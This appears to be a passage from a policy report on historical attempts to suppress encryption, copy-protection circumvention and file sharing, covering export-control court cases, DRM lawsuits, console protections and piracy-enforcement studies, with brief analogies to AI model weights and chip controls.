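Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wanted to publish a cipher called Snuffle. According to the IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*, he submitted the source code and explanatory papers to the State Department in June 1992. The department treated the code as a munition. In 1996 a federal district court in California held that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unconstitutional prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking. The court reached the same conclusion about the Commerce Department's version of the rules in 1997.

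On May 6, 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court agreed by two votes to one. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel found that the controls violated the First Amendment as applied to source code, and that judges could not separate this part from the controls on other encryption products. On September 30, the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) ordered a rehearing before more judges and withdrew the panel's opinion, so it was no longer precedent. The rehearing never took place. When new regulations appeared in 2000, the government asked the court to declare the case moot, and Diffie and Landau report that it did. Many popular accounts end with the panel's decision and conclude that the courts struck down the export controls.

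Peter Junger taught a course on computers and the law at Case Western Reserve University and wanted to post encryption programs on a website. The Commerce Department told him that a printed textbook chapter containing such code needed no licence but that an electronic copy did. In 1998 a district court sided with the government, reasoning that source code is mainly a device for making a computer work. The Sixth Circuit appeals court reversed that decision in April 2000, holding that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court did not strike down the controls, but held that they deserved intermediate scrutiny because code also makes computers do things. It sent the case back for the lower court to consider under the new regulations.

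Under intermediate scrutiny, the government must show that the harm it fears is real and that its rule would reduce that harm. This is easier to show for code that exists in only one place than for code that anyone can already download from a foreign website. The Sixth Circuit's ruling thus left room to restrict some source code, but a restriction was less likely to survive if the code was already available abroad.

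### How many foreign products were there?

Opponents of the controls counted foreign encryption products to try to settle how available encryption was abroad. *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) listed 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 of them, about a fifth, used ciphers stronger than the Data Encryption Standard.

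The researchers started from a database that the company Trusted Information Systems had maintained since 1993. They posted requests for information to mailing lists and newsgroups, read trade magazines, and searched the web. This added 149 products to the December 1997 total. Some of the increase came from better searching. For example, Mexico's count rose from one to six because the researchers found one company with five products. Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group campaigning against the controls, paid for part of the study.

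A listing in Trusted Information Systems' database showed only that somebody advertised the product. In 1996 the company had physical copies of fewer than 10% of the products listed. The National Research Council read some of the foreign brochures and manuals and found serious mistakes. One British program accepted keys a single character long, and an Israeli one let users choose a key length of zero. American products weren't reliably better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography took less than two hours to open files protected by four out of eight popular American programs.

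Foreign companies profited from the restrictions in at least one market. Brokat, a German company founded in 1994, won half of the European market for internet banking software by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in American browsers. Baltimore Technologies, based in Ireland and Britain, sold a program that routed a 40-bit browser's traffic through its own 128-bit encryption, so customers could keep the American browser and buy only the stronger encryption from abroad. These are cases of displacement, in which a suppressed activity moves to another supplier, and here it took only a few years.

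Seventeen years later, Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (2016) to show that a law requiring back doors would fail. They asked the more than 250,000 readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to submit products and received about 600. Searches of Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub brought the total to 865 products from 55 countries. Of these, 546 came from outside the United States, and 44% of the foreign products were free.

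The drop from 805 foreign products to 546 does not mean that encryption became scarcer. Both surveys were incomplete, and Schneier and colleagues suggest that the world needed fewer separate products once anyone could download software from anywhere. Almost none of the 1999 products appeared in the later survey. Some products had also become difficult to assign to a country. After the anonymous developers of the disk-encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, programmers in France, Germany and Tanzania continued it in separate versions.

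Together, the counts are strong evidence that a determined foreigner could get good encryption, but they do not measure how many people used it. In a joint study in January 1996, the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose foreign software with encryption built in, the kind most likely to reach people who had never thought about security.

### The 1996 study and the end of the controls

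Thirteen of the sixteen members of the panel behind the 1996 study received security clearances and could see the government's secret evidence, unlike the group that designed the voluntary review of papers. The chairman, Kenneth Dam, had been a senior official in the Reagan administration. Opponents expected the panel to defend the controls.

The National Research Council concluded that the advantages of wider encryption outweighed the disadvantages. Members cleared to see the secret evidence said it was important for operations but not essential to the policy debate. The council recommended relaxing the controls without abolishing them and making products with 56-bit keys easy to export. In return, companies would give the government their full technical specifications, including source code. The council thought export controls could slow the spread of products but could not contain knowledge,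 and had worked reasonably well on hardware but less well on software.

The Clinton administration relaxed export controls more slowly than the panel wanted, and for two years it tied the changes to key recovery, a new name for key escrow.

| Date | What changed |
|---|---|
| Late 1996 | The Commerce Department takes over most encryption exports. For 1997 and 1998, companies may export 56-bit products if they promise to develop key recovery |
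| September 1998 | Companies no longer need to make that promise for products of up to 56 bits |
| Late 1998 | The 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agree not to control mass-market products of up to 64 bits |
| January 2000 | Key length stops being a major factor. Companies may export retail products of any strength after a one-time review |
| July 2000 | Companies no longer need licences for exports to the European Union and several close partners |

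Each time the US government relaxed its limits, customers already wanted stronger encryption than the new rules allowed. By the time it freed 56-bit keys, buyers wanted 128-bit keys, which cost no more to provide. The Wassenaar export-control agreement was briefly a diplomatic success for Washington because it implied controls on anything stronger. But each member could decide how to apply the agreement, and European governments became less willing to follow US policy after the ECHELON reports.

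In 1999, a bill to loosen export controls on encryption passed all five U.S. House committees with jurisdiction. On September 16, before the bill reached a vote of the full House, Vice President Al Gore announced that the administration would change the rules itself. Diffie and Landau note that this preserved the executive branch's control over future rules, and that Gore needed Silicon Valley's support for a presidential campaign. The armed forces also wanted to buy ordinary commercial software, and manufacturers were unlikely to put good encryption in it if that meant they could not export it. Free programs written by loose groups of volunteers had no single manufacturer from whom officials could demand compliance.

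The intelligence agencies had also become less committed. Officials publicly defended the controls by citing terrorists, drug dealers and paedophiles, which pushed their proposals toward what police needed, such as court-ordered access to one suspect's messages. The NSA wanted to search foreign communications in bulk, and key recovery would have done little to help with that. The 2000 rules protected more of what the NSA cared about. Under them, according to the Bureau of Export Administration's *2001 Foreign Policy Report* (2001), the government still reviewed products before sale, required reports afterward, and could block sales of strong encryption to foreign governments and armed forces.

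The export controls lasted more than eight years after PGP leaked in 1991, so a leak was not enough to end them. They ended when online commerce made encryption valuable to ordinary businesses, and the companies the government had relied on to restrict encryption became its most powerful opponents.

### Did the controls work?

The controls had some success in delaying the spread of encryption abroad, although the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called them futile at best because anyone abroad could download strong encryption from websites outside American jurisdiction. The National Research Council concluded that the controls had a "nontrivial impact" on the use of cryptography worldwide. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, the controls clearly reduced their exports of encryption, and very few foreign companies offered encryption inside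 general-purpose software as a substitute. Supporters could also point out that much of the traffic intercepted around the world was still unencrypted.

That last fact is weaker evidence than it looks, because encryption was also rare in the United States, where it was legal. People may not have cared about encryption. The National Research Council thought that indifference and export controls were probably both responsible for its rarity.

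Comparing Netscape's two browser versions helps to separate these causes. Americans could legally have either version, but most ended up with the weaker one because the company could not put the stronger one on an open download page. Without the controls, even users who were indifferent to encryption would have received the 128-bit version without asking for it. The controls therefore seem to have delayed strong encryption in mass-market software by several years. The delay can hardly have been much more than eight years, since web browsers and online shops barely existed before the 40-bit deal of 1992.

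Diffie and Landau write that the United States used export controls for fifty years to prevent the widespread use of cryptography, and that the policy succeeded for forty of them. Both opposed the controls, and Diffie had co-invented the technology that the NSA most wanted to contain, so they had no motive to exaggerate the policy's success. But few civilians wanted encryption for most of those forty years, which made the controls easier to enforce.

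The delay also affected some groups more than others. Major foreign powers built their own ciphers and were unaffected, and criminals who worried about surveillance could download PGP. The controls mostly kept strong encryption from people who would have used whatever came with their computer. This still helped an agency that collected traffic in bulk, but it did little against the specific targets officials cited in public.

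### FREAK and Logjam

Some of the harm from the controls appeared fifteen years after they ended. The designers of TLS, the protocol that encrypts traffic between browsers and websites, included "export-grade" options so that American products could connect to the weakened versions sold abroad. After the rules changed in 2000, many server operators left these options on because they seemed harmless, since no modern browser would request them.

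On March 3, 2015, researchers disclosed a flaw called FREAK that made the old options dangerous. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server would reply with a 512-bit public key, the maximum under the 1992 deal. The browser should have rejected a key it had not requested, but because of a programming mistake, Safari, Internet Explorer and some versions of Chrome accepted it. The attacker could then work out the private key and read or alter everything that followed. By 2015, working out the key took less than half a day on rented computers and cost about $100.

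In *Attack of the week* (2015), the cryptographer Matthew Green reported scans by University of Michigan researchers. Of 14 million websites with certificates that browsers trusted, 36.7%, or about 5.1 million, still supported export-grade keys. Most of these seemed to belong to content distribution networks, companies that deliver web pages for many other sites, so a few firms accounted for much of the exposure.

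New South Wales, Australia, was less than two weeks from an election in which citizens could vote online through iVote, whose website relied on one of the vulnerable servers. *The New South Wales iVote System* (2015) describes how an attacker could have used FREAK against this badly configured outside server to compromise the voting system itself. American export controls from the 1990s had thus created a risk for Australian voters.

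*Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, by Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, describes Logjam, an attack that came two months after FREAK. Logjam exploited the export-grade form of the key exchange that Diffie and Hellman had published in 1976. The key exchange relies on a large prime number. Most of the work of breaking it depends only on that prime, and many servers used the same one. After a single long calculation on the most common 512-bit prime, the researchers could attack connections to 80% of the servers that supported the export-grade option. *The problem of popular primes* (2016) reports that 8.4% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable when the researchers published.

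These scans counted exposed servers, not successful attacks, and the export rules were only one cause of the exposure. FREAK also required a mistake in the browsers, and Logjam required a flaw in TLS itself. Server operators had also had fifteen years to turn off the old options, which was simple once they knew to do it. Adrian later told Threatpost that about 1% of servers still supported the option that Logjam used.

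## 1996–2024: Copy protection and the laws against breaking it

While the US government was trying to keep strong encryption from spreading, film studios and record companies wanted to put encryption into millions of homes to stop customers from copying what they had bought. Digital rights management (DRM) is technology that controls what people can do with a film, song, book or program after they receive it. From 1996, governments backed DRM with laws against breaking it and, in some countries, against supplying the tools to break it. Companies and prosecutors used these laws to frighten individual programmers and had mixed results in court, but they could not remove the tools from the internet. DRM worked better when a company needed only a few months of protection, or when customers depended on a machine or service that the company still controlled.

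### Why the customer has to hold the key

Digital rights management (DRM) encrypts content for a recipient the sender distrusts, whereas the sender and recipient of an encrypted email usually both want to keep it from strangers. A DVD player must decrypt a film to show it, so the key has to be inside a device that the customer owns and can take apart. Designers can make the key harder to find by hiding it in a chip or disguising the code that uses it.

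The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit's *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) describes how copy protection worked for DVDs. The studios were reluctant to release films on disc without it, and in mid-1996 electronics and computer companies developed the Content Scramble System (CSS) for them. Each player manufacturer paid a fee for a set of "player keys" and promised to keep the keys secret and to build players that showed the film without letting anyone copy the file.

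The secret then had to stay hidden in every player sold. This was very unlikely, by the same arithmetic as for other leaks. If a million people own a player and one in 100,000 is able and willing to extract a key, the chance that nobody does is (1 − 0.00001)^1,000,000, or about 0.005%.

### A ban on tools

In December 1996 the members of the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), the United Nations agency for copyright and patents, adopted two treaties that gave DRM legal protection. Article 11 of the Copyright Treaty (WIPO, 1996) obliges countries to provide "effective legal remedies" against people who circumvent the technology that authors use to protect their works, but it does not mention tools for doing so.

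The US Congress went further in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, which made it illegal to break protection that controls access to a work. The Act also banned making, importing or offering the public a tool that was designed mainly for circumvention, had little other commercial use, or was marketed for circumvention, even if the toolmaker never copied a protected work.

Congress hoped to stop piracy before the copying took place. Finding the few programmers who could write a decryption tool would have required far less surveillance than watching what millions of people copied at home. Lewis Kaplan, the trial judge in the first major case, contrasted decryption programs with printed books. A copyright owner could once trace pirated books back to whoever had the press, but everyone who receives a decryption program can send out perfect copies of it, so the spread is potentially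 "exponential rather than linear." Kaplan gave this as a reason to restrict such programs, but it is also a reason to doubt that a restriction will work once a program has been released.

The Act has exceptions, including for encryption research and for making programs work together. Every three years the Librarian of Congress can also exempt people if the ban would prevent their lawful use of copyrighted works. The Librarian's exemptions cover only the act of breaking the protection, so someone allowed to unlock a film may find that nobody can legally supply the tools.

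### DeCSS in New York and Norway

In October 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, published DeCSS, a program that turned a protected DVD into an ordinary video file. He and two people he had met online had taken the necessary keys from a licensed software player. Johansen said they wanted to watch DVDs on Linux, an operating system for which no licensed player existed. A Norwegian appeals court later found the encryption too easy to crack, and SpaceDaily linked this to American export limits on key length. But a longer key would not have stopped DeCSS, because its developers did not have to guess it.

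Within months, hundreds of websites had posted DeCSS. The studios sent letters demanding its removal, and some sites complied. In January 2000 eight studios sued Eric Corley, the publisher of the hacker magazine *2600*, who had posted the program alongside an article about it. Corley obeyed Judge Kaplan's order to take the program down, but he kept linking to sites that had it and urged more people to post it. In August, Kaplan permanently barred him from posting the program or knowingly linking to it in order to spread it.

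The appeals court upheld the order in November 2001. It accepted that code can be speech, but held that the Act regulated only what DeCSS made a computer do, and compared the program to a skeleton key. Kaplan had acknowledged that the program was already widely available, but this was no defence, and he hoped that his decision would at least warn others. The order bound only Corley and his company, and other people ran most of the sites with copies.

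In Norway, by contrast, a court acquitted Jon Johansen in January 2003, and an appeals court did so again that December. *Norwegian Teenager Jon Johansen Acquitted in DVD Case* (2003), from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which also helped defend Corley, traces the criminal charges to a request from the American film industry. Norway did not yet have a law against circumvention tools, so prosecutors relied on a statute against gaining unlawful access to data.

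*Court of Appeal Decision in Norwegian DVD Case* (Rieber-Mohn, 2004) gives the appeals court's reasons. Johansen had bought his films, and Norwegian law allowed people to make private copies, which was reasonable because discs are easily damaged. A notice on the packaging could not take that right away. Publishing the program was not a crime either, since it had a lawful use and prosecutors had not proved that anyone had used it to copy unlawfully obtained films. Kaplan had considered lawful uses irrelevant under the DMCA.

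The prosecutors gave up in January 2004, according to EDRi's *Norway* (2004). Norway banned circumvention tools the following year, almost six years after DeCSS appeared.

### The threat against Edward Felten

In 2000 a recording-industry project called the Secure Digital Music Initiative (SDMI) invited the public to try to defeat several protection technologies. Most were watermarks, signals hidden in music that would make a player reject unauthorised copies. Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and his colleagues took part and wrote a paper on the weaknesses they found.

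Seventeen days before Felten and his colleagues were due to present the paper, Matthew Oppenheim, an executive of the Recording Industry Association of America and secretary of the SDMI Foundation, sent Felten a letter. Oppenheim (2001), in *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, warned that publication could lead to legal action under the DMCA, and urged Felten to withdraw the paper and make sure the conference's copies were destroyed. He also sent the letter to Princeton's general counsel, the head of Felten's department, and the commanding officer of the Naval Research Laboratory, where the conference's programme chair worked.

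Felten withdrew the paper on April 26, explaining that litigation was expensive and uncertain "regardless of the merits of the other side's case" (Felten 2001). Joseph Meyer's letter about cryptography papers had a similar effect in 1977. In both cases the researchers might well have won in court, but their employers would have shared the risk.

This time the delay lasted less than four months. The researchers sued for the right to publish, and after the industry promised not to sue them, they presented the paper in August. A federal judge dismissed their suit that November. EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002) reports that the government had told the court the DMCA did not apply to scientists studying access controls. Felten's team accepted this assurance and did not appeal, so no court decided whether the DMCA could block a scientific paper.

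### The arrest of Dmitry Sklyarov

The Russian company ElcomSoft sold a $99 program that removed the restrictions on Adobe's e-books. In July 2001, after complaints from Adobe, the FBI arrested Dmitry Sklyarov, the program's 26-year-old lead engineer, at a hacker convention in Las Vegas where he had given a talk about it. Programmers protested, and Adobe withdrew its support for the case against him. According to a news report circulated in *Verdict's in* (McCullagh, 2002), prosecutors then set aside the charges in exchange for his testimony against his employer.

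ElcomSoft argued that American courts had no jurisdiction. Judge Whyte disagreed in *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002), because customers had obtained the program in the United States and had paid an American business for it. He therefore did not have to decide whether the DMCA applied to conduct abroad. The company was within reach of American law because it sold to Americans, and Sklyarov because he had travelled to Las Vegas, whereas Johansen had stayed in Norway and given his program away.

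In December 2002 a jury acquitted ElcomSoft. According to *ElcomSoft verdict* (2002), the judge had told jurors they could convict only if the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to break the law. The foreman said afterward that the jury had also had trouble with the idea that e-book buyers had no rights at all.

But ElcomSoft no longer sold the program anywhere, its president said in *Russian software firm found innocent in copyright violation trial* (Porterfield, 2002). The company still sold other decryption software to customers including the FBI. The prosecution failed, but Adobe and the prosecutors still got a commercial product withdrawn. They had much less leverage over people who gave programs away.

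### The AACS key

HD DVD and Blu-ray discs, which went on sale in 2006, used a more careful design, the Advanced Access Content System (AACS). The organisation that licensed the system could revoke a leaked key so that it would not work on discs made afterward. In February 2007 a hobbyist posted online a single 32-character number that worked as a key for the discs then on sale.

In April the licensing organisation began demanding that websites remove the number. Digg, a popular site whose users submitted and ranked links, complied on May 1. Its users then filled the front page with posts containing the number, and that night Digg's founder announced that the site would stop deleting them. The demands probably gave the number a far larger audience than it would have had on the forum where it first appeared.

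The licensing organisation replaced the key on later discs, but somebody published the new one before the end of May. Revoking the old key also did nothing to protect discs already sold, since their contents could not be changed.

### The "darknet" argument

Four Microsoft engineers had explained in 2002 why this kept happening. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" for all the ways in which people pass copies to one another, from lending discs to file-sharing networks. (The word now usually refers to hidden websites.)

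The engineers assumed that some customers will always get a copyable version of anything sold widely, that people will copy what they want if they can, and that fast connections link them. Under these assumptions, a single unprotected copy can supply everyone, however well the other copies are protected. A tool like DeCSS weakens protection further because it spreads over the same networks, so once one person has broken the protection, everyone else can too. The engineers called such systems vulnerable to "break once, break everywhere," and noted that the DeCSS code had even appeared on T-shirts.

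The engineers thought even a weak DRM system would be highly effective if people could share only within small, isolated groups, because a copy made in one group would not reach the others. DRM's effectiveness depends on how quickly copies spread, which depends on bandwidth and on whether people can search for files that strangers have. The engineers also excluded military and industrial secrets, which few people ever hold. Their argument therefore applies to published AI weights such as Kimi K3's, but not to weights that a company keeps on its own servers.

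The assumption that somebody will obtain a copyable version has held up well for films and music, although the engineers set no deadline for it. In 2002, when fast connections were scarce, they thought that only very determined people would download a film. Fast connections are now common. It is less clear that people will copy whatever they can. The engineers advised companies to compete with piracy on price and convenience, and warned that stronger DRM could reduce sales by making the paid version less useful than the free one. This advice makes sense only if many people will pay for something they could get for free.

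### What a few months of protection are worth

Denuvo, a protection system for PC games, provides a way to measure how many. Hackers have removed it from some games within days of release and from others only after months. William Volckmann, an economist at the University of North Carolina, compared the games' revenue before and after hackers removed it. His 2024 study covered 86 Denuvo games released on Steam, an online shop for PC games, between September 2014 and the end of 2022, according to heise online's *Games*.

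Publishers rarely disclose sales. According to KitGuru's *Study shows Denuvo is only effective up to 12 weeks after release*, Volckmann instead estimated changes in revenue from the number of new customer reviews and, for single-player games, the average number of people playing. He found that revenue was about 19% lower in each week that a cracked version was available. The effect on a game's total revenue depended on when the crack appeared, as App2Top summarises:

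| When hackers cracked the game | Loss of total revenue |
|---|---|
| Release week | About 20% |
| Six weeks after release | About 5% |
| Twelve weeks after release | Close to zero |

The losses shrink because games earn most of their money early. If a crack reduces revenue by a share *d* in every remaining week, and the game has already earned a share *F* of what it would ever earn, the total loss is

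*d* × (1 − *F*).

With *d* at 19%, a total loss of 5% means about 26% of the revenue was still to come. By this rough calculation, a typical game in the sample earned about three-quarters of its revenue in the first six weeks. Volckmann saw little reason to keep Denuvo for more than three months, especially since many players dislike it. TechSpot notes that several large publishers already remove it after the launch period.

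The estimates assume that chance determines which games hackers crack early. Volckmann found that neither price nor user ratings predicted early cracks, which supports this assumption, but hackers may have had preferences that his data did not capture. Reviews and player counts are also imperfect substitutes for sales. Every game in the sample launched with Denuvo, so the comparison misses customers who refused to buy a game because of it.

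Even so, the results weaken the darknet argument as a prediction of what people will do. Games cracked in their first week still earned about 80% of what they would have earned otherwise, so most paying customers kept paying when a free copy was available. The study also shows that protection can be worth having even if someone will certainly break it, as long as what it protects loses value quickly. Games meet that condition better than dangerous software does. Newer AI models overtake older ones, but a model that could help someone build a weapon would still be dangerous after twelve weeks.

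### Game consoles

A PC will run almost any program its owner gives it. Console makers design both the machine and its copy protection, and they build the machine to run only games they have approved. Typically, the maker uses a secret key to add a digital signature to each approved game, and the console checks the signature with a matching public key. Someone who takes the console apart can read the public key but cannot use it to sign a pirated game.

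This is an important difference from a DVD player, which had to contain the secret itself. Biddle and colleagues had judged it easier to tie a program to a particular machine than to protect a film, because the machine has to resist tampering but does not have to hide a secret. They added that people had already broken every such system for software.

People kept breaking the protections on consoles. In December 2010 a group of hackers showed that Sony had repeatedly used the same number where its PlayStation 3 signatures required a random one, which made it possible to calculate the secret signing key. In 2018 researchers revealed a flaw in the permanent startup code of the Nintendo Switch's chip, which Nintendo could fix in new consoles but not in those it had already sold. But each owner who wanted to use such a flaw usually had to alter their console or avoid updating it, whereas a cracked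 PC game runs on any suitable PC.

Console makers can also act against owners without going to court, because much of a console's value depends on the maker's online services. In November 2009 Microsoft banned reportedly hundreds of thousands of modified Xbox 360 consoles from its online service. Their owners could still play copied games at home, but not against other people over the internet. Microsoft could check each console when it connected, so it did not have to find or search anyone's house.

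There is some evidence that these measures reduce piracy. PC Gamer's *The state of PC piracy in 2016* (2016) looked at the 100 most popular games on The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, and found that PC games accounted for 94.6% of the activity. The count covered only one site and did not adjust for how many people owned each kind of machine. But the gap between PC and console games is large, and the extra trouble of modifying a console probably explains some of it.

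### Protecting files, machines and services

What a company can do after someone breaks its protection depends on what it has handed over.

| Product | What the customer has | What the company can do after a break |
|---|---|---|
| DVD | The whole film, and a player containing the keys | Almost nothing |
| Blu-ray disc | The whole film, and a player with revocable keys | Change the keys for future discs |
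| PC game with Denuvo | The whole program | Improve the protection for future games |
| Console game | The whole program, and a machine that checks it | Update the machine, or bar it from online services |
| Online multiplayer game | Part of the program | Refuse the connection |

An online multiplayer game is hard to pirate because much of the program runs on the company's servers. To play without permission, someone has to steal the missing part or write a replacement, which hobbyists have done for some popular games. Streaming does not protect a film in this way, since the whole film still has to reach the viewer's screen. The protection depends on customers not receiving the thing worth copying, and a company that offers an AI model only over the internet does not give them the weights.

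Scher cited the poor record of copy protection in discussing chips that run only approved AI models. That record comes mostly from films, music and PC software, where customers had a complete copy and could run it on an open machine. Game consoles are a closer precedent, and their protection has often lasted for years and made piracy inconvenient for ordinary owners. But an organisation with thousands of AI chips could pay for far more expertise than a typical console owner, and would need to defeat the restriction only on its own machines. It could also keep those machines offline, where the manufacturer could not inspect them or cut them off.

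## 1999–2026: Enforcement against file sharing and pirate sites

Copy protection fails once a single unprotected copy gets out. After that, copyright owners can only pursue the people who share it, the websites that help others find it, or the companies that carry the traffic. Record companies and film studios have pursued all three since 1999, and economists have measured the results more carefully than for any other attempt to suppress software or files. Where enforcement had an effect, legal sales or viewing typically rose by 6% to 36%, but the largest of these gains had almost vanished six months later.

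### Napster, Grokster and their successors

A college student wrote Napster in a few months and released it in 1999. It let people copy songs from one another's computers. Napster's servers stored no music, but they held the index that users searched, so a court could stop the whole network by acting against one company. Record companies sued in December 1999, and Napster shut down in July 2001 after a judge ordered it to keep their songs out of the index.

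Users moved to Aimster and AudioGalaxy, then to LimeWire, Morpheus and Kazaa, and later to eDonkey and BitTorrent, according to EFF's history of the lawsuits (2008). Many of the newer programs had no central index. Instead, users' computers passed searches to one another, so the network could keep running even if the company that wrote the software went bankrupt.

The industry then sued the software makers over their users' copyright infringement. In a 1984 case about Sony's Betamax video recorder, the US Supreme Court had protected companies whose products had substantial lawful uses. File-sharing programs also had some lawful uses, such as sharing concert recordings with the band's permission. But in June 2005, the Court held in *MGM v. Grokster* that a company was liable if it actively encouraged copyright infringement. Kazaa, iMesh and BearShare agreed to filter out infringing files,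 and many of their users switched to programs without filters.

The record companies won most of these cases, but many people could write replacement programs. One unemployed programmer wrote most of BitTorrent, and EFF estimated that most computer science undergraduates could write a file-sharing program in a few weeks. By 2008 the surviving networks ran on open protocols that did not depend on any one company, which often left only the users to sue.

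### Suing thirty thousand people

On September 8, 2003, American record companies sued 261 people for sharing songs. Investigators working for the Recording Industry Association of America (RIAA) had easily found the computers involved. They ran the same file-sharing programs as the users, searched for the companies' songs, and recorded the internet address of each computer that offered one. But only the internet provider could match an address to a customer.

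At first the RIAA got names through a provision of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act that let it demand them without asking a judge. It had issued more than 3,000 of these demands when a federal appeals court ruled, in December 2003, that the provision did not cover files on customers' own computers. After that the record companies had to sue unnamed defendants and ask a judge to order disclosure. The companies also mistakenly accused a grandmother with a Macintosh of using Kazaa, which ran only on Windows, and sued a West Virginia woman who had been dead for months.

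EFF counted at least 30,000 people whom the industry had sued, settled with or threatened within five years. In early 2004, a survey by the Pew Internet and American Life Project suggested that more than 20 million Americans used file-sharing software. If that number stayed constant, the chance of becoming a target over the five years was

30,000 ÷ 20,000,000 = 0.15%,

or about one in 670. For a single year it was about one in 3,300. Most targets settled for between $3,000 and $11,000, so by Stigler's formula the expected penalty was between $4.50 and $16.50 for five years of file sharing. A song on iTunes cost 99 cents. Even at the higher figure, someone who wanted more than 17 songs could expect to save money by pirating them.

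The risk to individual users differed widely from the average. The RIAA targeted people who offered files to others, so those who only downloaded were much safer, and those who shared thousands of songs were at greater risk. People seem to have understood this. *Graduated Response Policy and the Behavior of Digital Pirates* (Arnold, Darmon and colleagues, 2014) cites a 2006 finding by Bhattacharjee and colleagues that the suits affected heavy sharers far more than light ones. A defendant who refused to settle could also lose much more. In 2007 a jury ordered Jammie Thomas to pay $222,000 for sharing 24 songs, although the judge threw out the verdict a year later and granted her a new trial.

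It is harder to say whether the suits reduced file sharing overall. In Pew's surveys, the share of internet users who said they downloaded music fell from 29% in March 2003 to 14% at the end of the year, but Pew's researchers said the publicity might have made people less willing to admit it. A company that monitored the networks found that traffic doubled between September 2003 and June 2005.

EFF, which had opposed the lawsuits from the start, concluded that they had failed. But file sharing might have grown even faster without them, and because the whole country faced the lawsuits at once, researchers had no unaffected Americans to compare with. Fred von Lohmann, an EFF lawyer, was more careful in IP-Watch's *Both Sides Claim Victory in US Music Industry File Sharing Litigation* (2008). He said there was "insufficient evidence" that the suits were a strong deterrent, though they had surely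 put off some people and perhaps led others to swap files privately among friends. In December 2008 the industry announced that it would stop suing users in bulk and seek the help of internet providers instead.

### Sweden's six months

Sweden gave economists the comparison that the United States lacked. On April 1, 2009, a new law let copyright owners obtain the identities of suspected file sharers from internet providers. Norway and Finland made no such change that day. This is a natural experiment, in which an event outside the researchers' control affects some places and leaves similar ones alone. The usual way to analyse one is called difference-in-differences:

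effect = (change in Sweden) − (change in the neighbouring countries).

The subtraction removes the effect of anything that affected all three countries equally, such as a recession or a popular album. It gives the right answer only if Sweden would otherwise have followed the same trend as its neighbours. Nobody can observe that directly, so researchers usually check whether the countries followed similar trends before the event.

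*Piracy and music sales* (Adermon and Liang, 2014) estimated that the law cut Swedish internet traffic by 16% and raised music sales by 36% in its first six months. Copyright Evidence's *Adermon and Liang (2011)* describes the data as quarterly sales of recorded music and traffic through internet exchange points, where providers hand data to one another. The traffic figure covers all online activity, so file sharing must have fallen by more than 16%. If file sharing made up 45% of Swedish traffic, the share EFF reported for the whole internet, and other traffic didn't change, file sharing fell by more than a third.

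The effect on films was much weaker. *Piracy, Music and Movies* (Adermon and Liang 2010), an earlier version of the study, found no significant change in cinema ticket or DVD sales. A pirated song is nearly the same as a purchased one, but someone who downloads a film may not have been planning to see it in a cinema.

Almost all of the effect disappeared after six months. TorrentFreak's *Anti-Piracy Law Boosted Music Sales, Plunged Internet Traffic* (2014) reports that traffic and sales of physical music returned to normal and only the rise in digital sales lasted. Adermon and Liang suspect that the law stopped deterring people because court cases were few and slow. In the first few years the authorities brought only a handful of file sharers to justice, while hundreds of thousands of Swedes took steps to get around the law. Traffic had dropped on the day the law took effect, before anyone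 could have lost a case, so people were reacting to the risk they expected. They went back to file sharing as they learned how small the risk was.

### France's warnings

France tried to reach far more people than lawsuits could. A 2009 law created an agency called HADOPI, which received reports of infringement from copyright owners and emailed the account holder a warning. After a second offence, it sent a registered letter. After a third within a year, it could refer the case to a court, which could suspend the person's internet access for up to a month.

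*The Effect of Graduated Response Anti-Piracy Laws on Music Sales* (Danaher, Smith and colleagues, 2014) used data from the four largest record companies to compare weekly iTunes sales in France with those in Britain, Germany, Italy, Spain and Belgium from July 2008 to May 2011. French sales followed the same trend as the others until March 2009, when the National Assembly began debating the HADOPI law and Google searches for its name jumped. French sales then rose above the trend and stayed there for two years. Song sales were 22.5% higher than the comparison predicted, or about 491,000 a week instead of 401,000, and album sales were 25% higher.

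The agency sent its first warning in September 2010, eighteen months after sales had started to rise. If the law caused the rise, it did so mainly through publicity.

The newspaper *Le Monde* suggested another cause, that new iPhone owners may have started buying music, according to Techdirt's *iPhone Data Debunks Recording Industry's Report On How French Three Strikes Law* (2012). The newspaper compared iTunes sales with French searches for "iPhone" and found five matching peaks, at two iPhone launches and three Christmases. But Danaher and colleagues found that ownership of Apple devices had grown about as fast in France as it had on average in the comparison countries. It had grown fastest in Spain, where iTunes sales showed no significant rise relative to the other countries. Short peaks also don't easily explain a gap that lasted two years.

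Their other evidence is weaker. If the law worked by discouraging piracy, the music that people pirated most should have gained most. Sales of rap and hip-hop rose by 30%, rock and pop by 17%, and classical, jazz, folk and Christian music by 7%. This is the expected order, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out chance. The music industry's international federation also paid Danaher to present the results and write a non-technical version for its own use.

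Arnold and colleagues reached a different conclusion from a survey of 2,000 French internet users, which a polling company conducted in May 2012. About 22% said they used the peer-to-peer networks that HADOPI monitored, and 30% said they used illegal sources that it did not monitor, such as direct download sites. On average, respondents put the chance of getting caught at 36%. Those who put it ten points higher were about one percentage point less likely to use the monitored networks. This small difference was no longer statistically significant when the researchers allowed for the possibility that people's own piracy had shaped their view of the risk.

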